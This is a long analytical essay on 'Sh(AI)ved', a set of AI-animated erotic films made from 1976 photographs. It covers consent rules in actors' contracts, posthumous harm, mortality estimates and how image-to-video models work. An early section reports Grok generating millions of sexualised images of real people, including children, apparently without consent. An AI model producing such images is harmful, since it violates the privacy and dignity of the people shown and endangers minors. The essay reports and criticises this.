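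The Center's researchers took a random sample of 20,000 images from the 4.6 million that Grok's image feature produced between 29 December and 8 January. They used an AI tool to find photorealistic sexualised images of people, and reported that it had an F1 score of 95%, a measure that combines the share of flagged images that were correct with the share of relevant images the tool found. The tool flagged 12,995 images, or 65% of the sample, which scales up to about three million, or 190 a minute. The researchers checked the tool's results for children by hand and counted 101 images, which scales up to about 23,000. Because that count is so small, chance alone could move the estimate for children by roughly a fifth in either direction.

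"Sexualised" here covers sexual positions and sexual fluids, but also anyone in underwear, swimwear or similarly revealing clothes, so the three million images are not all nudes. More importantly for Sh(AI)ved, the researchers did not collect the users' prompts or the original pictures. They say they therefore could not tell how many images lacked the consent of the person shown, how many started from an already sexualised picture, or how many started from no picture.

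OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-generated summary, drops that caveat and gives the estimate as three million "non-consensual" images. Far Out words the figures more accurately, but introduces them with a sentence about nude images of real people.

Two other analyses found that a large part of what Grok produced was sexualised pictures of women. The New York Times (2026) estimated, conservatively by its own account, that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised imagery of women. AI Forensics' *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), which examined over 20,000 Grok images and 50,000 user requests, found people in minimal attire in 53% of the images, and 81% of those people appeared to be women. Multiplying the two percentages gives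 about 43%, close to the newspaper's figure. The two analyses used different definitions, and neither counted images made without consent.

In May, people on social media had recently seen an AI tool turn ordinary photographs of women into enormous numbers of sexual images, and Sh(AI)ved looked like more of the same. Cultpix also argued with its critics on X, the platform where the Grok images had appeared. Gramfors wanted to discuss changing attitudes to nudity, but according to Digital Watch, regulators and campaigners had come to treat sexual AI images as a matter of harm and rights rather than taste. Nobody has measured how much the Grok scandal influenced the critics, but both Landymore and Far Out brought it up unprompted.

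The scandal hasn't ended either. In June, a few weeks after the Cannes publicity, IBTimes UK published *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026). In September, Hutchinson (2026) reported in *X continues to host CSAM content* that a Canadian child-protection group had found Grok was still generating banned content.

The comparison with Grok is only partly fair as an argument against Sh(AI)ved. In both cases somebody used AI to make new sexual images of real people, apparently without asking them. But many Grok users started with ordinary photographs of people who had never posed for anything sexual, while the models in Sh(AI)ved had posed for erotic photographs. The Grok images also included children and politicians, among them Sweden's deputy prime minister, shown in a bikini. The closest equivalent to Sh(AI)ved would be a Grok edit of a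 picture that was already erotic, and the Center's researchers could not say how many such edits there were or whether the people in them minded.

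## The case for asking again, and the problem of models who have died

The main complaint about Sh(AI)ved is that apparently nobody asked the models, and it would mostly disappear if they had agreed to the films in 2026. This suggests a middle position, that such films are acceptable if everyone shown gives new permission for that film and gets a share of what it earns. People who take this view can agree with Cultpix that adults may choose to appear in erotica, and with the critics that agreeing to a photograph is not agreeing to a film. They also don't need to know what the models signed in 1976, because a new agreement would settle the matter.

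Others in Cannes were already working on the same idea. TheWrap's *AI Surprise in Cannes* (2026) describes Scott Mann, co-founder of the AI company Flawless, promoting tools that help actors make sure nobody uses their likeness without consent. The contracts that actors' unions have negotiated set out in the most detail what fresh permission should contain.

### Terms in the actors' contracts

The American actors' union SAG-AFTRA went on strike for four months in 2023, with AI among the main issues. The contract that followed set rules for digital replicas, computer-made performances that imitate a particular real person. The German actors' union BFFS, together with the public-sector union ver.di, reached a similar agreement with film producers in February 2025. Wolters Kluwer's *From Hollywood to Germany*, a legal comparison of the two, finds that both make consent and payment the main conditions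 for using a replica. There is no sign that either contract binds Multiformat or Cultpix, but both show what an industry that wants to use these tools counts as proper permission.

The closest category to Sh(AI)ved in the American contract is the "independently created" replica, which a producer makes without the performer's participation and uses in a film the performer didn't work on. Under the terms in SAG-AFTRA's *Digital Replicas 101*, the producer must give a "reasonably specific description of the intended use" before the performer decides, and can obtain consent only for specific projects, not blanket consent for later ones. The German agreement also requires consent when a producer builds the replica from old recordings.

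Cultpix's "motion and sound" defence would be weak under these contracts, which treat added speech as a substantial change. If an American producer alters a background actor's lips and adds dialogue, the producer must upgrade the actor to a day performer, the grade for actors hired by the day.

SAG-AFTRA tightened a related rule in its 2026 contract, which 91.4% of voting members approved, according to Screen Daily. Producers may alter a performance without asking again if the result stays within the original script, performance or recording. The Association of Talent Agents' *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026) explains that "scripted" now refers only to a script the performer had received by the day they last performed the scene, so a producer can't write new lines afterwards and treat them as part of the original job. By that standard, Multiformat would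 have needed the models' agreement to the dialogue, which they presumably never saw.

Nudity requires a more detailed agreement. SAG-AFTRA's *Quick Guide for Scenes Involving Nudity and Simulated Sex* calls for a rider, a written attachment to the contract that describes the parts of the body the film will show, the sex acts the performer will simulate and how the finished film will depict them. Nude publicity material needs a separate clause. A producer may not use digital technology to show a performer naked or in a sex act without prior consent.

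The guide contains one exception that helps Cultpix a little. If a performer signs a rider and then withdraws before filming, the producer may still make the scene with a digital double, within the terms of that rider. An old permission can therefore authorise a digital sex scene, but only if it described the scene. (The union's contracts forbid real sex acts, so nobody designed these rules for pornography.)

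The fee depends on the work the replica replaces. Wolters Kluwer explains that both agreements use "fictitious shooting days", the days a performer would have needed to act the scenes in person. If Multiformat's films would have taken two days to shoot, each model would get two days' pay. American performers can also earn residuals, further payments as a film keeps earning money. The 2026 contract extends residuals to independently created replicas and sets a day's pay as the minimum fee. The planned discs and tapes could earn some income to share, though probably not much.

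Mondaq's *Importance of Digital Replica Consents Under the SAG-AFTRA Commercials Contract* describes the standard consent form for American commercials, which has a table for listing each intended use and lets the performer request a copy of the result. A similar form for Sh(AI)ved could easily list each film, its dialogue and the places where Cultpix would show it.

The contracts have weaknesses as a template. Both allow some uses without consent, such as parody and criticism in the United States and uses protected by artistic freedom in Germany, and Cultpix might argue that its experiment comments on changing attitudes. Consent is also not always freely given. SAG-AFTRA's *A.I. Consent* (2024) tells members that a producer can refuse to hire someone who won't agree to a replica. A retired magazine model can refuse more freely, because she would lose only the fee.

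Sophie Dee's app is the best-documented case of an adult performer authorising a sexual replica. But running a business like this is different from licensing a likeness to an outside film-maker, so the app is weak evidence of the terms a model from 1976 would accept.

### Val Kilmer's posthumous role

The contracts also cover performers who have died. In the American one, consent given in life stays valid after death unless the performer limited it. A producer who needs new consent must get it from the estate or, if there is none, from the union. The German agreement is stricter about using a replica in later productions. The performer must have agreed to those uses while alive, or the producer must ask whoever inherited the rights.

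A film with Val Kilmer is the most prominent recent use of the American terms. Kilmer died in April 2025, aged 65. In March 2026 First Line Films announced that an AI version of him would co-star in "As Deep as the Grave", an independent film about the archaeologists Ann and Earl Morris. Kilmer had signed on years earlier as Father Fintan, a Catholic priest and Native American spiritualist, but was too ill to play the part. According to the Associated Press' *An AI-rendered Val Kilmer will posthumously appear in a new film* (2026), his estate gave permission and is being paid, and the film-makers said they had followed SAG-AFTRA's guidelines.

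We have fairly good evidence of what Kilmer wanted. He had accepted this role, and TheWrap's *Val Kilmer’s Daughter Defends Late Actor’s AI Film Performance* recounts that he worked with Sonantic on an AI version of his voice after he lost his natural voice to throat cancer. Far Out's *Val Kilmer’s daughter supports bringing him back from the dead with AI* quotes his daughter Mercedes Kilmer saying on television that he had "approved the use of AI" to complete the film. Her statement isn't independent evidence, because the estate has a financial interest in the film, but it fits what he did while he was alive.

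The argument continued despite the permission. Mercedes Kilmer told the same programme that people with precarious careers tended to see AI as a threat, a view she called "absolutely valid", while more established people saw licensing as a way to protect an actor's ownership. That dispute is mostly about jobs, which are hardly a concern for retired models.

Monica Castillo's objection in *AI documentaries won’t let the dead rest* (The A.V. Club, 2026) applies more closely to Sh(AI)ved. Castillo criticises Ava DuVernay's documentary "14th" for using AI to animate people in historical photographs, most of which show Black social clubs or come from schools. Multiformat also used AI to animate people in old photographs. Castillo finds animating the dead "ghoulish" with or without permission. If that's right, new agreements wouldn't have made Sh(AI)ved any better to watch. But this is mainly a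 judgement about film-making, and a film can be ghoulish without wronging anyone in it.

The makers of "As Deep as the Grave" knew whose estate to ask, and Kilmer had already accepted his role. Nobody has publicly named any of the models in Sh(AI)ved, so anyone following the same procedure would first have to find out who they were.

### How many of the models have probably died

A life table can be used to test the Bluesky commentator's claim, quoted by Landymore, that "statistically at least a few" of the models have died. If a share *s* of women who were 25 in 1976 live to 75, and their deaths are independent, the chance that ten such women are all alive at 75 is *s*¹⁰, so the chance that at least one has died is 1 − *s*¹⁰.

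Statistics Sweden's *Kohortdödligheten i Sverige* (2020) follows women born in the same year through their lives. Out of every 100,000 girls born in 1940, 94,935 were alive at 25 and 76,402 at 75. The chance that a woman alive at 25 lived to 75 was therefore *s* = 76,402/94,935, or about 0.805. The chance that at least one of the ten had died would be 1 − 0.805¹⁰, or about 89%.

That is probably a little too high, because the models would have been born around 1951 and survival has been improving. The same tables give 0.777 for women born in 1930 and 0.790 for those born in 1935. If the trend continued, *s* would be about 0.84 for the models' generation, and the chance would be a little over 80%. Using 0.85 for simplicity gives 80%.

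"At least a few" is a stronger claim than "at least one", and it depends heavily on how many models there were, which nobody has reported. The table gives the results for both values of *s*, counting "a few" as three or more. The figure of four is the number of people in Cultpix's publicity still.

| Number of models | At least one has died (*s* = 0.85 to 0.805) | At least three have died (*s* = 0.85 to 0.805) |
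|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48% to 58% | 1% to 3% |
| 10 | 80% to 89% | 18% to 31% |
| 20 | 96% to 99% | 60% to 78% |

If the films used ten or more models, the commentator is therefore very likely right that at least one of them has died. Three or more deaths are likely only if the cast was larger.

The calculation treats all the models as women, although men posed too, and men die earlier. Among Swedes born in 1930, 62% of the women but only 45% of the men reached 80. It also assumes that erotic models lived as long as other people, for which there is no evidence either way. The models' ages matter more than the exact cohort. If the ten women were 20 at the time, the 1940 figures give 77%, and if they were 30, the 1935 figures give 97%.

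The country matters less. Norwegian women born in 1950 had only slightly higher mortality before 60 than Swedish women. *Rise, stagnation, and rise of Danish women's life expectancy* reports that Danish women's life expectancy fell 3.5 years behind that of Swedish women between 1975 and 2000, but it traces the gap to women born between 1915 and 1945, who would have been over 30 in 1976.

The same figures mean that most of the models are probably alive. Out of ten women aged 25 in 1976, about eight would have reached 75. The critics concentrated on the dead, but more of the models would be living people in their seventies whom someone could ask. But the chance that all ten are alive is only 11% to 20%, so a rule requiring fresh permission from every model would probably rule out some of the films.

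### Whether a film can wrong someone who has died

A dead model can't be distressed by a film or lose anything because of it. If death is the end of a person, it's hard to see who the victim could be.

The philosopher Joel Feinberg answered this in *Harm to Others* (1984), which defines harming a person as setting back one of their interests. A person has an interest in something if they have a stake in how it turns out, and it can turn out badly without their knowing. In Feinberg's example, a libel that spreads in a remote part of the country damages the victim's reputation even if the victim never hears of it. If living people can be harmed without finding out, then the fact that the dead will never find out doesn't show that they can't be harmed.

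But Feinberg still had to say who suffers the harm. He took his answer from George Pitcher's "The Misfortunes of the Dead" (1984), which distinguishes the corpse from the person as they were when alive. Nothing can harm the corpse in the relevant sense, but later events can still be bad for the person who was alive, because those events make it true that the person's hopes were going to fail. Suppose a model spent forty years hoping that her children would never learn about the magazine, and a film reveals it to them after she dies. On this view, the film harms the woman who had that hope.

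Pitcher's argument does not require the film to change the past, because he distinguishes making something true from causing it. If the world were destroyed during the term of the president after Ronald Reagan, it would have been true while Reagan was in office that he was the second-to-last president. The destruction would make this true without changing anything that happened during Reagan's term.

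Ernest Partridge rejected the idea of posthumous harm in "Posthumous Interests and Posthumous Respect" (1981), a response to Feinberg's earlier essays. Partridge argued that an interest needs someone to have it, so a person's interests end at death. He still thought that people should carry out wills and keep promises to the dead, but for the sake of the living, who want to know that others will respect their wishes after they die. They can have this assurance only if society keeps up the practice.

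Pitcher's distinction answers Partridge's main point, since the interest belonged to a living person. But it has an odd consequence for timing. Feinberg accepted that the harm dates from when the person first acquired the interest. A woman who left the studio in 1976 hoping never to appear in a sex film would already have been in a harmed condition, because of something a Norwegian company would do fifty years later. Joan Callahan, in "On Harming the Dead" (1987), thought that people believe in such harms largely because they picture the dead as they were in life. This plausibly explains the belief, but it doesn't refute Pitcher, whose argument is about the person as they were in life.

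On Feinberg's and Pitcher's view, whether a model in Sh(AI)ved would have a complaint depends on whether that person cared about never appearing in a sex film. The model need not have foreseen AI, since a general wish to control one's sexual image would be enough. But no one can say which of the models cared without knowing who they were.

Partridge's view doesn't depend on the wishes of any particular model. The actress Jodi Long, a SAG-AFTRA vice-president, gave a similar reason in 2024 when she testified to California senators in support of a bill to protect dead performers. In her testimony, published by SAG-AFTRA, she said people should be able to live and die "without the fear of becoming someone else's unpaid digital puppet". Living people have that fear, and publicity about Sh(AI)ved could give it to anyone who has ever posed for an erotic picture, even if every model in the films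 would have been delighted.

So even people who deny that the dead can be wronged have a reason to object to the films. They disagree with Feinberg about who the film-makers owe something to, and this affects which rule they would choose for models nobody can find.

### Whether relatives can give permission

The actors' contracts let an estate consent for a dead performer, as Kilmer's did. An estate couldn't do this for sexual images if Benn is right that nobody can consent to them for another person, a point she illustrates with an unconscious patient. On that view, a model's children could license a film in which their mother played a priest, but not one based on her erotic photographs.

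Distinguishing a dead model from the patient does little for Cultpix. One could reply that the patient may wake up and has a body that others must not touch, while a dead model has no future experiences to protect. But if the dead have no interests left, the relatives have nobody to represent and can give only their own permission. If the dead do have interests, being dead doesn't make it any easier for someone else to choose their sexual performances for them.

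A relative can still provide evidence. If a model left a letter saying that anyone could turn the pictures into films, the relative who presents it isn't making the decision for her. The letter would need to be fairly specific, for the same reasons SAG-AFTRA requires specific descriptions. In the Kilmer case, too, the most useful thing was the evidence of what he had wanted, rather than his daughter's approval.

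A sexual film of a dead model could distress the model's living relatives, so a film-maker has a reason to listen if they object, even though their consent can't replace the model's. A veto could go too far if the relatives were merely embarrassed by something the model had been proud of. But it would only prevent a new film, and the photographs would still exist.

### Rules for models nobody can find

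A film-maker may search honestly and still not learn who a model was, or whether that person is alive. The simplest rule is not to make a new sexual film from that person's pictures. This avoids guessing at a stranger's wishes, and fairly little is lost, because Cultpix could still show the photographs themselves if it had the rights. Some of the loss would fall on models who would have enjoyed the films and the fee. The rule also seems too strict for very old material. Without a time limit, it would forbid anyone to animate an erotic photograph from the 1880s, even though everyone who knew the model died long ago. A time limit is easy to justify on Partridge's approach, since few people worry about what will happen to their pictures in 140 years. It is harder to justify on Feinberg's, because an interest doesn't obviously expire. Fifty years is too short on either approach, because most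 of the models are probably still living.

Another rule would allow the film after a documented search. SAG-AFTRA does something like this when a producer can't find a dead performer's representative. The union promises to make sure the producer has exhausted "all reasonable avenues" before it acts, and it suggests searching official registries such as California's. For the 1976 models, a search would start with the publisher's payment records and the photographer's files.

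A search is worth requiring because it would probably find some living models, who could then decide for themselves. They might well refuse. Lena Forsén, for example, eventually asked engineers to stop using her centrefold as a test image. But failing to find a model doesn't give the film-maker permission. In the American system, the performers' union then decides, but no such body exists for anonymous magazine models. If Cultpix judged for itself whether it had searched hard enough, it would have a commercial reason to stop early. A public appeal that included the pictures could also expose the people it was meant to protect, so the search would have to be discreet.

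The last option is to change the models' faces and voices. To protect queer people fleeing persecution, David France's documentary "Welcome to Chechnya" (2020) replaced their faces with those of American activists. The German agreement offers a demanding test of such a disguise. It requires a producer who creates an artificial performer to get the consent of any real performer whose acquaintances could recognise them in it. The makers of an erotic film would have to consider scars, tattoos and body shape as well as the face. The voices are less of a problem, because the makers of Sh(AI)ved presumably invented them.

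Disguise would greatly reduce the risk that a model's family finds out. It wouldn't satisfy Benn, whose argument doesn't depend on anyone recognising the person, and it would make the films more like the usual face-swapped deepfake. It would also mainly benefit the film-maker, unlike the disguise in "Welcome to Chechnya", which benefited the people on screen.

For sexual films, the best rule is to search for the models first, use only those who agree, and leave out the rest at least for as long as they could still be alive. A documented search or a disguise might be enough for a harmless clip of someone waving from a 1976 street scene, because a wrong guess would do less harm. For erotica, Multiformat could reshoot the poses with paid adults who had read the script, though this would lose the original faces, as disguising them would.

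## What AI adds to a photograph

In image-to-video generation, an AI system makes a clip from a still picture by generating a whole sequence of new frames, and sometimes the sound as well. Cultpix told its critics that it and its partners had "added motion and sound" to the photographs, which makes the process sound like putting a soundtrack on a slide show. But the new frames can show the people in the pictures doing things, which a soundtrack can't.

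Nobody has reported which tools Multiformat used. But most current systems share a general method, which their developers have described in technical papers, and Multiformat probably used some version of it.

### From photograph to clip

Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) survey these systems in *Image-to-Video Diffusion* and define the task in terms of probability. Given a picture, and usually a written prompt, the system draws one clip from a range of possible clips. The picture makes some clips much more likely than others, but the same picture and prompt can produce a different clip each time.

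Raw video contains too many numbers to process efficiently, so a network called the encoder first compresses it. *Wan* (2025), a technical report by the Chinese company Alibaba on its Wan system, describes shrinking a video eightfold in height and width and fourfold in time. *FrameForge* (2026) reports that a newer system, HunyuanVideo 1.5, shrinks video sixteenfold in height and width and fourfold in time.

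A second and much larger network learns to remove noise from compressed videos. The developers take a real video, mix random noise into its compressed version and train the network to work out how to undo the damage. *FC-VFI* (2026) gives a standard version of this for image-to-video systems. With slightly simpler symbols, the noisy mixture is

*z*ₜ = (1 − *t*)*z* + *tε*

and training tries to make the following quantity as small as possible:

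*L*(*θ*) = E ‖*v*(*z*ₜ, *p*, *y*, *t*; *θ*) − (*ε* − *z*)‖²

- *z* is the compressed training video, and *ε* is random noise of the same size.
- *t* is a random number between 0 and 1 that sets how much noise goes into the mixture *z*ₜ.
- *p* is the compressed first frame of the video, and *y* is a text that describes the video.
- *v* is the network's output, and *θ* stands for all the adjustable numbers inside the network.
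- *ε* − *z* is the correct answer, which is the direction from the clean video to the noise.
- ‖ ‖² adds up the squared differences between the output and the correct answer, and E averages the result over many videos, noise samples and values of *t*.

As an example with a single number, suppose the clean value *z* is 0.8, the noise *ε* is −0.4 and *t* is 0.25. The mixture is 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × (−0.4) = 0.5, and the correct answer is −0.4 − 0.8 = −1.2. If the network outputs −1.0, the squared error is 0.04. An output of −1.2 would give back the clean value exactly, because 0.5 − 0.25 × (−1.2) = 0.8.

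To animate a photograph, a user supplies the picture and a prompt. The system starts from pure noise, with no clean video to recover. At each step the network estimates the direction of the noise, and the system subtracts a small part of it, until a compressed video remains.

Systems differ in how they feed in the photograph. Wan places it first in a row of otherwise blank frames, with a mask that marks which frames to preserve and which to generate. *LTX-Video* (HaCohen, Chiprut and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that leaves the photograph almost free of noise while everything after it begins as pure noise. A decoder then turns the compressed video back into ordinary frames. LTX-Video compresses so heavily that some fine details are lost and, in the paper's words, "must instead be generated", so even the texture of a person's hair may be partly new.

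Training compares the network's output with real videos of other people. It can't show the network what the person in the user's photograph did next, because nobody has that video. For image-to-video training, Alibaba's team kept only clips whose later frames resembled the first, which teaches the network to preserve the scene. Both teams also cut back on clips with little movement. So unless the prompt asks for stillness, a person who held a pose for a photographer in 1976 is likely to start moving, partly because the training data contained relatively few people who keep still.

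### One photograph and 119 new frames

A five-second clip at 24 frames a second has 5 × 24 = 120 frames. If the photograph supplies one of them, the software has to generate the other 119, or just over 99% of the clip. (Some systems count the supplied frame separately. LTX-Video's five-second clips have 121 frames, which leaves 120 to generate.)

Cultpix could fairly object that 99% exaggerates how much is new. If a woman's hair stirs slightly in the wind for five seconds, all 119 frames are new, but nearly everything in them comes from the photograph. Making the same clip at 48 frames a second would raise the number of new frames to 239 without adding any events. LTX-Video also generates frames in groups of eight, each packed into one compressed frame, so its 120 new frames come from only 15 compressed frames.

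The count is a poor measure because it treats appearance and movement alike. A face, a dress and a room carry over from the photograph into the later frames, but movement can't, because a sharp photograph doesn't show where anything is going. *What Happens Next?* (2025) tested this with scenes in which objects started from the same positions at different speeds. Given one frame, the network produced widely varying paths. Adding a second frame, which reveals the speed, cut its error scores by 18% to 45%, depending on the objects and the scoring method.

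A blurred photograph is better evidence of movement than a sharp one, because real movement caused the blur. In *Generating the Past, Present and Future from a Motion-Blurred Image*, Tedla, Zhu and colleagues (2025) describe a system that uses this blur to generate video clips. They applied it to historical photographs, including some of the Normandy landings and a 1971 Muhammad Ali boxing match. In one test, they merged seven frames of high-speed video into a single blurred image and had the system reconstruct those frames, plus the three before and the three after. Accuracy was steady across the seven frames but fell for the others, even though three frames at that speed last only an eightieth of a second. From one blurred photograph of a face, the system produced some clips of the head moving left and others of it moving right. Tedla and colleagues conclude that the system generates "what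 might plausibly have occurred" rather than recovering exactly what did.

Posed magazine photographs are presumably sharp, so they contain even less evidence of movement. The films must also last much longer than an eightieth of a second.

### Voices, words and lips

The photographs have no sound, so all the sound in Sh(AI)ved must come from elsewhere. There are two main ways to produce speech for a clip.

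Newer systems generate picture and sound together. In *Harmony* (2025), both start as pure noise, and the system gradually cleans them up side by side. The photograph can guide the picture, but the voice has no equivalent reference unless someone supplies a recording. *LTX-2* (HaCohen, Brazowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that generates speech from the words in the written prompt, with its own cadence, accent and emotional tone. Connections between the sound and picture parts of the network keep the lips in time with the words. Finally, a vocoder turns the result into an audible waveform.

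*MOVA* (2026), a report by the SII-OpenMOSS Team, describes a similar system that accepts a photograph as well as a prompt. Its training objective has one term for the picture and another of the same form for the sound. The team trained the system on clips of people speaking, from sources including films, vlogs and interviews. The voice may therefore suit the apparent age and sex of the person in the photograph, but it would match that person's real voice only by chance.

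The other method starts with speech, recorded by an actor or synthesised by a computer, and fits the mouth to it. *LiveSync* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changes the mouth and jaw while trying to preserve the rest of the face and the position of the head. According to Wang and colleagues, speech can also drive facial expression and head movements in other systems. If an actor reads a line angrily, the person in the photograph may look angry too.

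Cultpix's word "sound" covers very different additions, including the dialogue in Sh(AI)ved. Adding street noise to a photograph of a café changes almost nothing about how the people at the tables are portrayed, but adding a line of dialogue makes one of them say something.

### Why faces drift

Generated faces often stop looking like the original as a clip goes on. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Identity-Preserving Image-to-Video Generation via Reward-Guided Optimization*, trace this to the network being trained on real videos with noise added but generating new video from its own earlier output. Small errors build up, and the face moves towards what they call the "average face". Small faces and large movements make the problem worse.

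Researchers measured likeness with face-recognition software, which gives two pictures of a face a similarity score with a maximum of 1. In 600 scenes with small faces, the larger of two versions of Wan 2.2 scored 0.58 on average and the smaller 0.38. (A score of 0.58 doesn't mean the faces were 58% alike.) Extra training that rewarded likeness raised the larger version's score to 0.69. Without safeguards, the score rose to 0.75, but 58% of the clips had unnaturally stiff faces, up from 7%. A still face matches the photograph very well, so a film-maker who wants lively expressions may have to accept some loss of likeness.

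A turning head causes another problem, because the photograph shows the face from only one side. *FaithfulFaces* (2026) tested several systems that generate video of a given person and found that likeness generally fell for all of them as the head approached a full profile. The written prompt can also affect the face. *Slot-ID* (2026) found that one earlier system tended to drift towards a generic face that fitted the prompt. When *EditYourself* (2026) withheld reference pictures of the speaker, a beard began to grow after 72 frames of an edited video. When the system generated the frames entirely from noise, the person's whole appearance and the scene changed.

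Longer films are even harder, because LTX-Video was designed for clips of up to ten seconds. One way to make a longer film is to start each clip from the last frame of the previous one, so that only the first clip starts from a real photograph. *Frame Context Packing and Drift Prevention in Next-Frame-Prediction Video Diffusion Models* (2025) tested this kind of chaining and found that a score for anatomy differed by about 20 percentage points between the beginning and the end of the videos. Multiformat could have limited the damage by cutting often and starting each shot from another photograph in the spread.

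Developers are solving the technical problem of drift. In *Custom Forcing*, the likeness score of a chosen subject fell from 0.61 to 0.44 over 30 seconds without correction, but stayed near 0.60 with it. The paper appeared in October 2026, five months after Sh(AI)ved. Nobody has compared the films with the photographs, so it's unclear how closely the faces match. If Benn is right that closer resemblance strengthens a person's claim, better software will strengthen the claims of people in future films of this kind.

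### Taken, inferred and invented

Measuring how much the photograph determines each thing on the screen is more useful than counting frames. For example, a 1976 photograph might show a woman in a café, smiling and holding a cup. The table uses this measure to sort the contents of a clip that someone might make from that photograph.

| Group | In the café clip | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
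| Taken | The woman's face, clothes and opening pose, and the café | The photograph |
| Inferred | The far side of her face as she turns, the wall behind her chair, a blink, the sway of her hair | Training videos, within limits set by the photograph |
| Invented | She puts down the cup, tells the waiter a joke and laughs; her voice, her words and her apparent enjoyment | The prompt, training videos and chance |

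The difference between inferred and invented detail is one of degree. One way to tell them apart is to generate the clip several times and see what changes. *Time-adaptive Video Frame Interpolation based on Residual Diffusion* (2025) generated ten versions of each missing frame in animated films. The areas that differed between versions were mostly the ones the system got wrong.

Agreement between versions is weaker evidence when they all start from one photograph, because there is no true frame to check them against. Tedla and colleagues also animated a blurred photograph of a taxi, and it drove forwards in all four versions. Taxis usually drive forwards, but this one might have been reversing. Similarly, if the woman laughed in every version of the café clip, that would be better evidence of how people behave in the training videos than of what she did.

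Multiformat could reduce the guesswork if a magazine spread had several pictures from one session. Wan can take a first and a last frame and generate the frames between them. With two photographs at the ends of a 120-frame clip, the software would generate the other 118 frames and have to arrive at a pose that the person really held. But the photographer may have taken the two pictures twenty minutes apart, with a break and a change of lighting in between, and the five-second clip would still show something that never happened.

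Apparent pleasure is the hardest thing to attribute to either the photograph or the AI. The woman's smile in the first frame comes from the photograph, whatever she felt at the time. The AI invents everything that makes the smile look like a response, including its timing, the laugh that follows and her tone of voice. This matters for an erotic film because, if Easterbrook-Smith is right, viewers look for signs of real pleasure.

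### Comparison with colouring and with filling gaps

Colouring an old film leaves the shapes and movements in every frame as the camera recorded them. The colours may be wrong, as McKernan argued about wartime footage, but wrong colours don't change what the people in the film do. Colouring the 1976 photographs, if they were black and white, would have been a similarly limited change. In Loughrey's pictures of Khmer Rouge prisoners, however, the process went further than it should have and added smiles.

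Filling gaps is closer to what Multiformat did, because it creates frames that no camera took. *FC-VFI* does this for slow-motion video with the same type of mathematics that image-to-video systems use. But its new frames, like those in "They Shall Not Grow Old", lie between real ones. Five seconds of film at 16 frames a second contain 80 real frames, so any new frame placed between two of them is at most 1/32 of a second from a real one. In a five-second clip made from a single photograph, the last frame is almost five seconds from the only real one. A soldier can't do much in 1/32 of a second that the neighbouring frames don't show, but in five seconds the woman in the café could stand up and leave.

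Work on real footage isn't always faithful either. *Show and Polish* (2025), a system for restoring damaged video of faces, needed special measures to keep the faces looking like the real people. But a restorer can check the result against the footage, while someone animating a still photograph has no recorded movement to check against.

### Whether it is the same performance

The best argument that the films show the original performance is that the models were already acting. They posed, probably under a photographer's direction, and a series of pictures may have told a simple story that the films now animate. This is a reasonable description of a clip in which the people barely move, which could fairly be summarized as "added motion".

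Cultpix's phrase is literally true, but it isn't a fair summary of a film with dialogue. A screen performance is largely how a person moves, when they react and how they speak. The photographs capture a few moments of this at most. The rest comes from the prompt, the training videos, chance and any recording that Multiformat used for the voices. The films therefore contain a new performance with the appearance of the models photographed in 1976, and IBTimes UK was right to call them "synthetic performances".

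This answers only part of the critics' case. If a retired actor animated an old portrait of herself for her own birthday party, the software would still generate 119 frames and invent a voice, but she would have nothing to complain about. A small invention can also be serious. If someone animated a photograph of a politician so that she nodded once when an interviewer asked whether she took a bribe, almost everything on the screen would come from the photograph, but the nod would still be a lie about her. Whether a film wrongs someone therefore depends not only on how much is invented, but also on what the invented part shows the person doing and whether they agreed to it.

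## What the models agreed to in 1976

Nobody has published a model release for the 1976 photographs, so readers can't directly check Cultpix's claim that the models consented. But signed releases survive from lawsuits over other pictures, along with the judges' explanations of how they read them. A similar release could easily have let the magazine sell the 1976 photographs without settling whether the buyer could change them.

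### What a release looked like

In December 1954 the American fashion model Mary Jane Russell posed for the photographer Richard Avedon in an advertisement for the bookshop company Marboro. She and a man were in adjacent beds, reading educational books. Russell later sued over what happened to the picture, and the New York judge Levy reproduced the printed form she had signed in *Russell v. Books* (1959), usually known as *Russell v. Marboro Books*. In one sentence, she irrevocably consented to "the unrestricted use" of her name and picture, for advertising or trade, by Avedon, advertisers, customers and anyone they passed the rights to. She also gave up the right to inspect or approve the results.

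The form listed her fee as $80 for two hours. According to Russell's complaint, Marboro paid Avedon $500 for the finished picture and later sold the negative and artwork to another company for $200. There is no sign that Russell got a share. If the 1976 models also worked for a flat fee, as seems likely, nobody had to tell them about later sales.

Some models never found out how well their pictures had done. The Rialto Report's *Ruth Anderson* (2024) is an interview with a woman who worked as a pin-up for a few months and quit before the pictures reached the newsstands. Anderson was the most popular pin-up in America in 1970 but had little idea of it. The interviewer found her still living in Miami, a few blocks from where she had posed, so it is sometimes possible to trace a model after half a century, at least if someone knows her name.

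Russell's form set no time limit, didn't mention retouching, and had no space for a date of birth. She signed hundreds of these forms a year, and she signed this one before anyone had filled in the date, the client or the fee. Levy thought the blanks didn't matter.

A Nordic erotic magazine in 1976 may have used a similar form, a receipt with a line about publication, or nothing at all. Advertising photographers had reason to ask for broad rights, because their clients might reuse a picture for years. A magazine mainly needed to print the pictures once, although its publisher might have hoped to resell them abroad. A model who posed for the magazine and took the money agreed to appear in it, with or without paperwork. Whether the model agreed to anything more depends on the wording of any paperwork, or on what people said in the studio, which would be very hard to prove now.

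### Selling a picture and changing it

Russell alleged that in 1955 Marboro got the negative from Avedon by pretending to need it for more posters, then sold it to Springs Mills, a bedsheet maker known for tasteless advertising. Springs altered the picture so that her companion was an elderly man reading "Clothes Make the Man", a book with a reputation for vulgarity. It ran the altered picture in magazines with circulations in the millions and invited readers to suggest a caption. Russell said the advertisement made her look like a call girl.

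Levy had not yet heard any evidence. The defendants had asked the court to dismiss the claims, so the judge had to assume that Russell's account was true and decide whether it would give her a case.

Russell lost on the contract. She argued that Marboro had promised to use the picture only to advertise its books, and that the customs of fashion photography forbade reselling it. Levy refused to consider either point, because the form was clear and allowed other people to use the picture. Springs could have used the original photograph to advertise bedsheets, although Russell had posed for a book advertisement.

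This part of the ruling helps Cultpix. If a photographer in 1976 promised a model that the pictures would appear in only one magazine, and the model then signed a form like Russell's, the promise would not count under Levy's reasoning.

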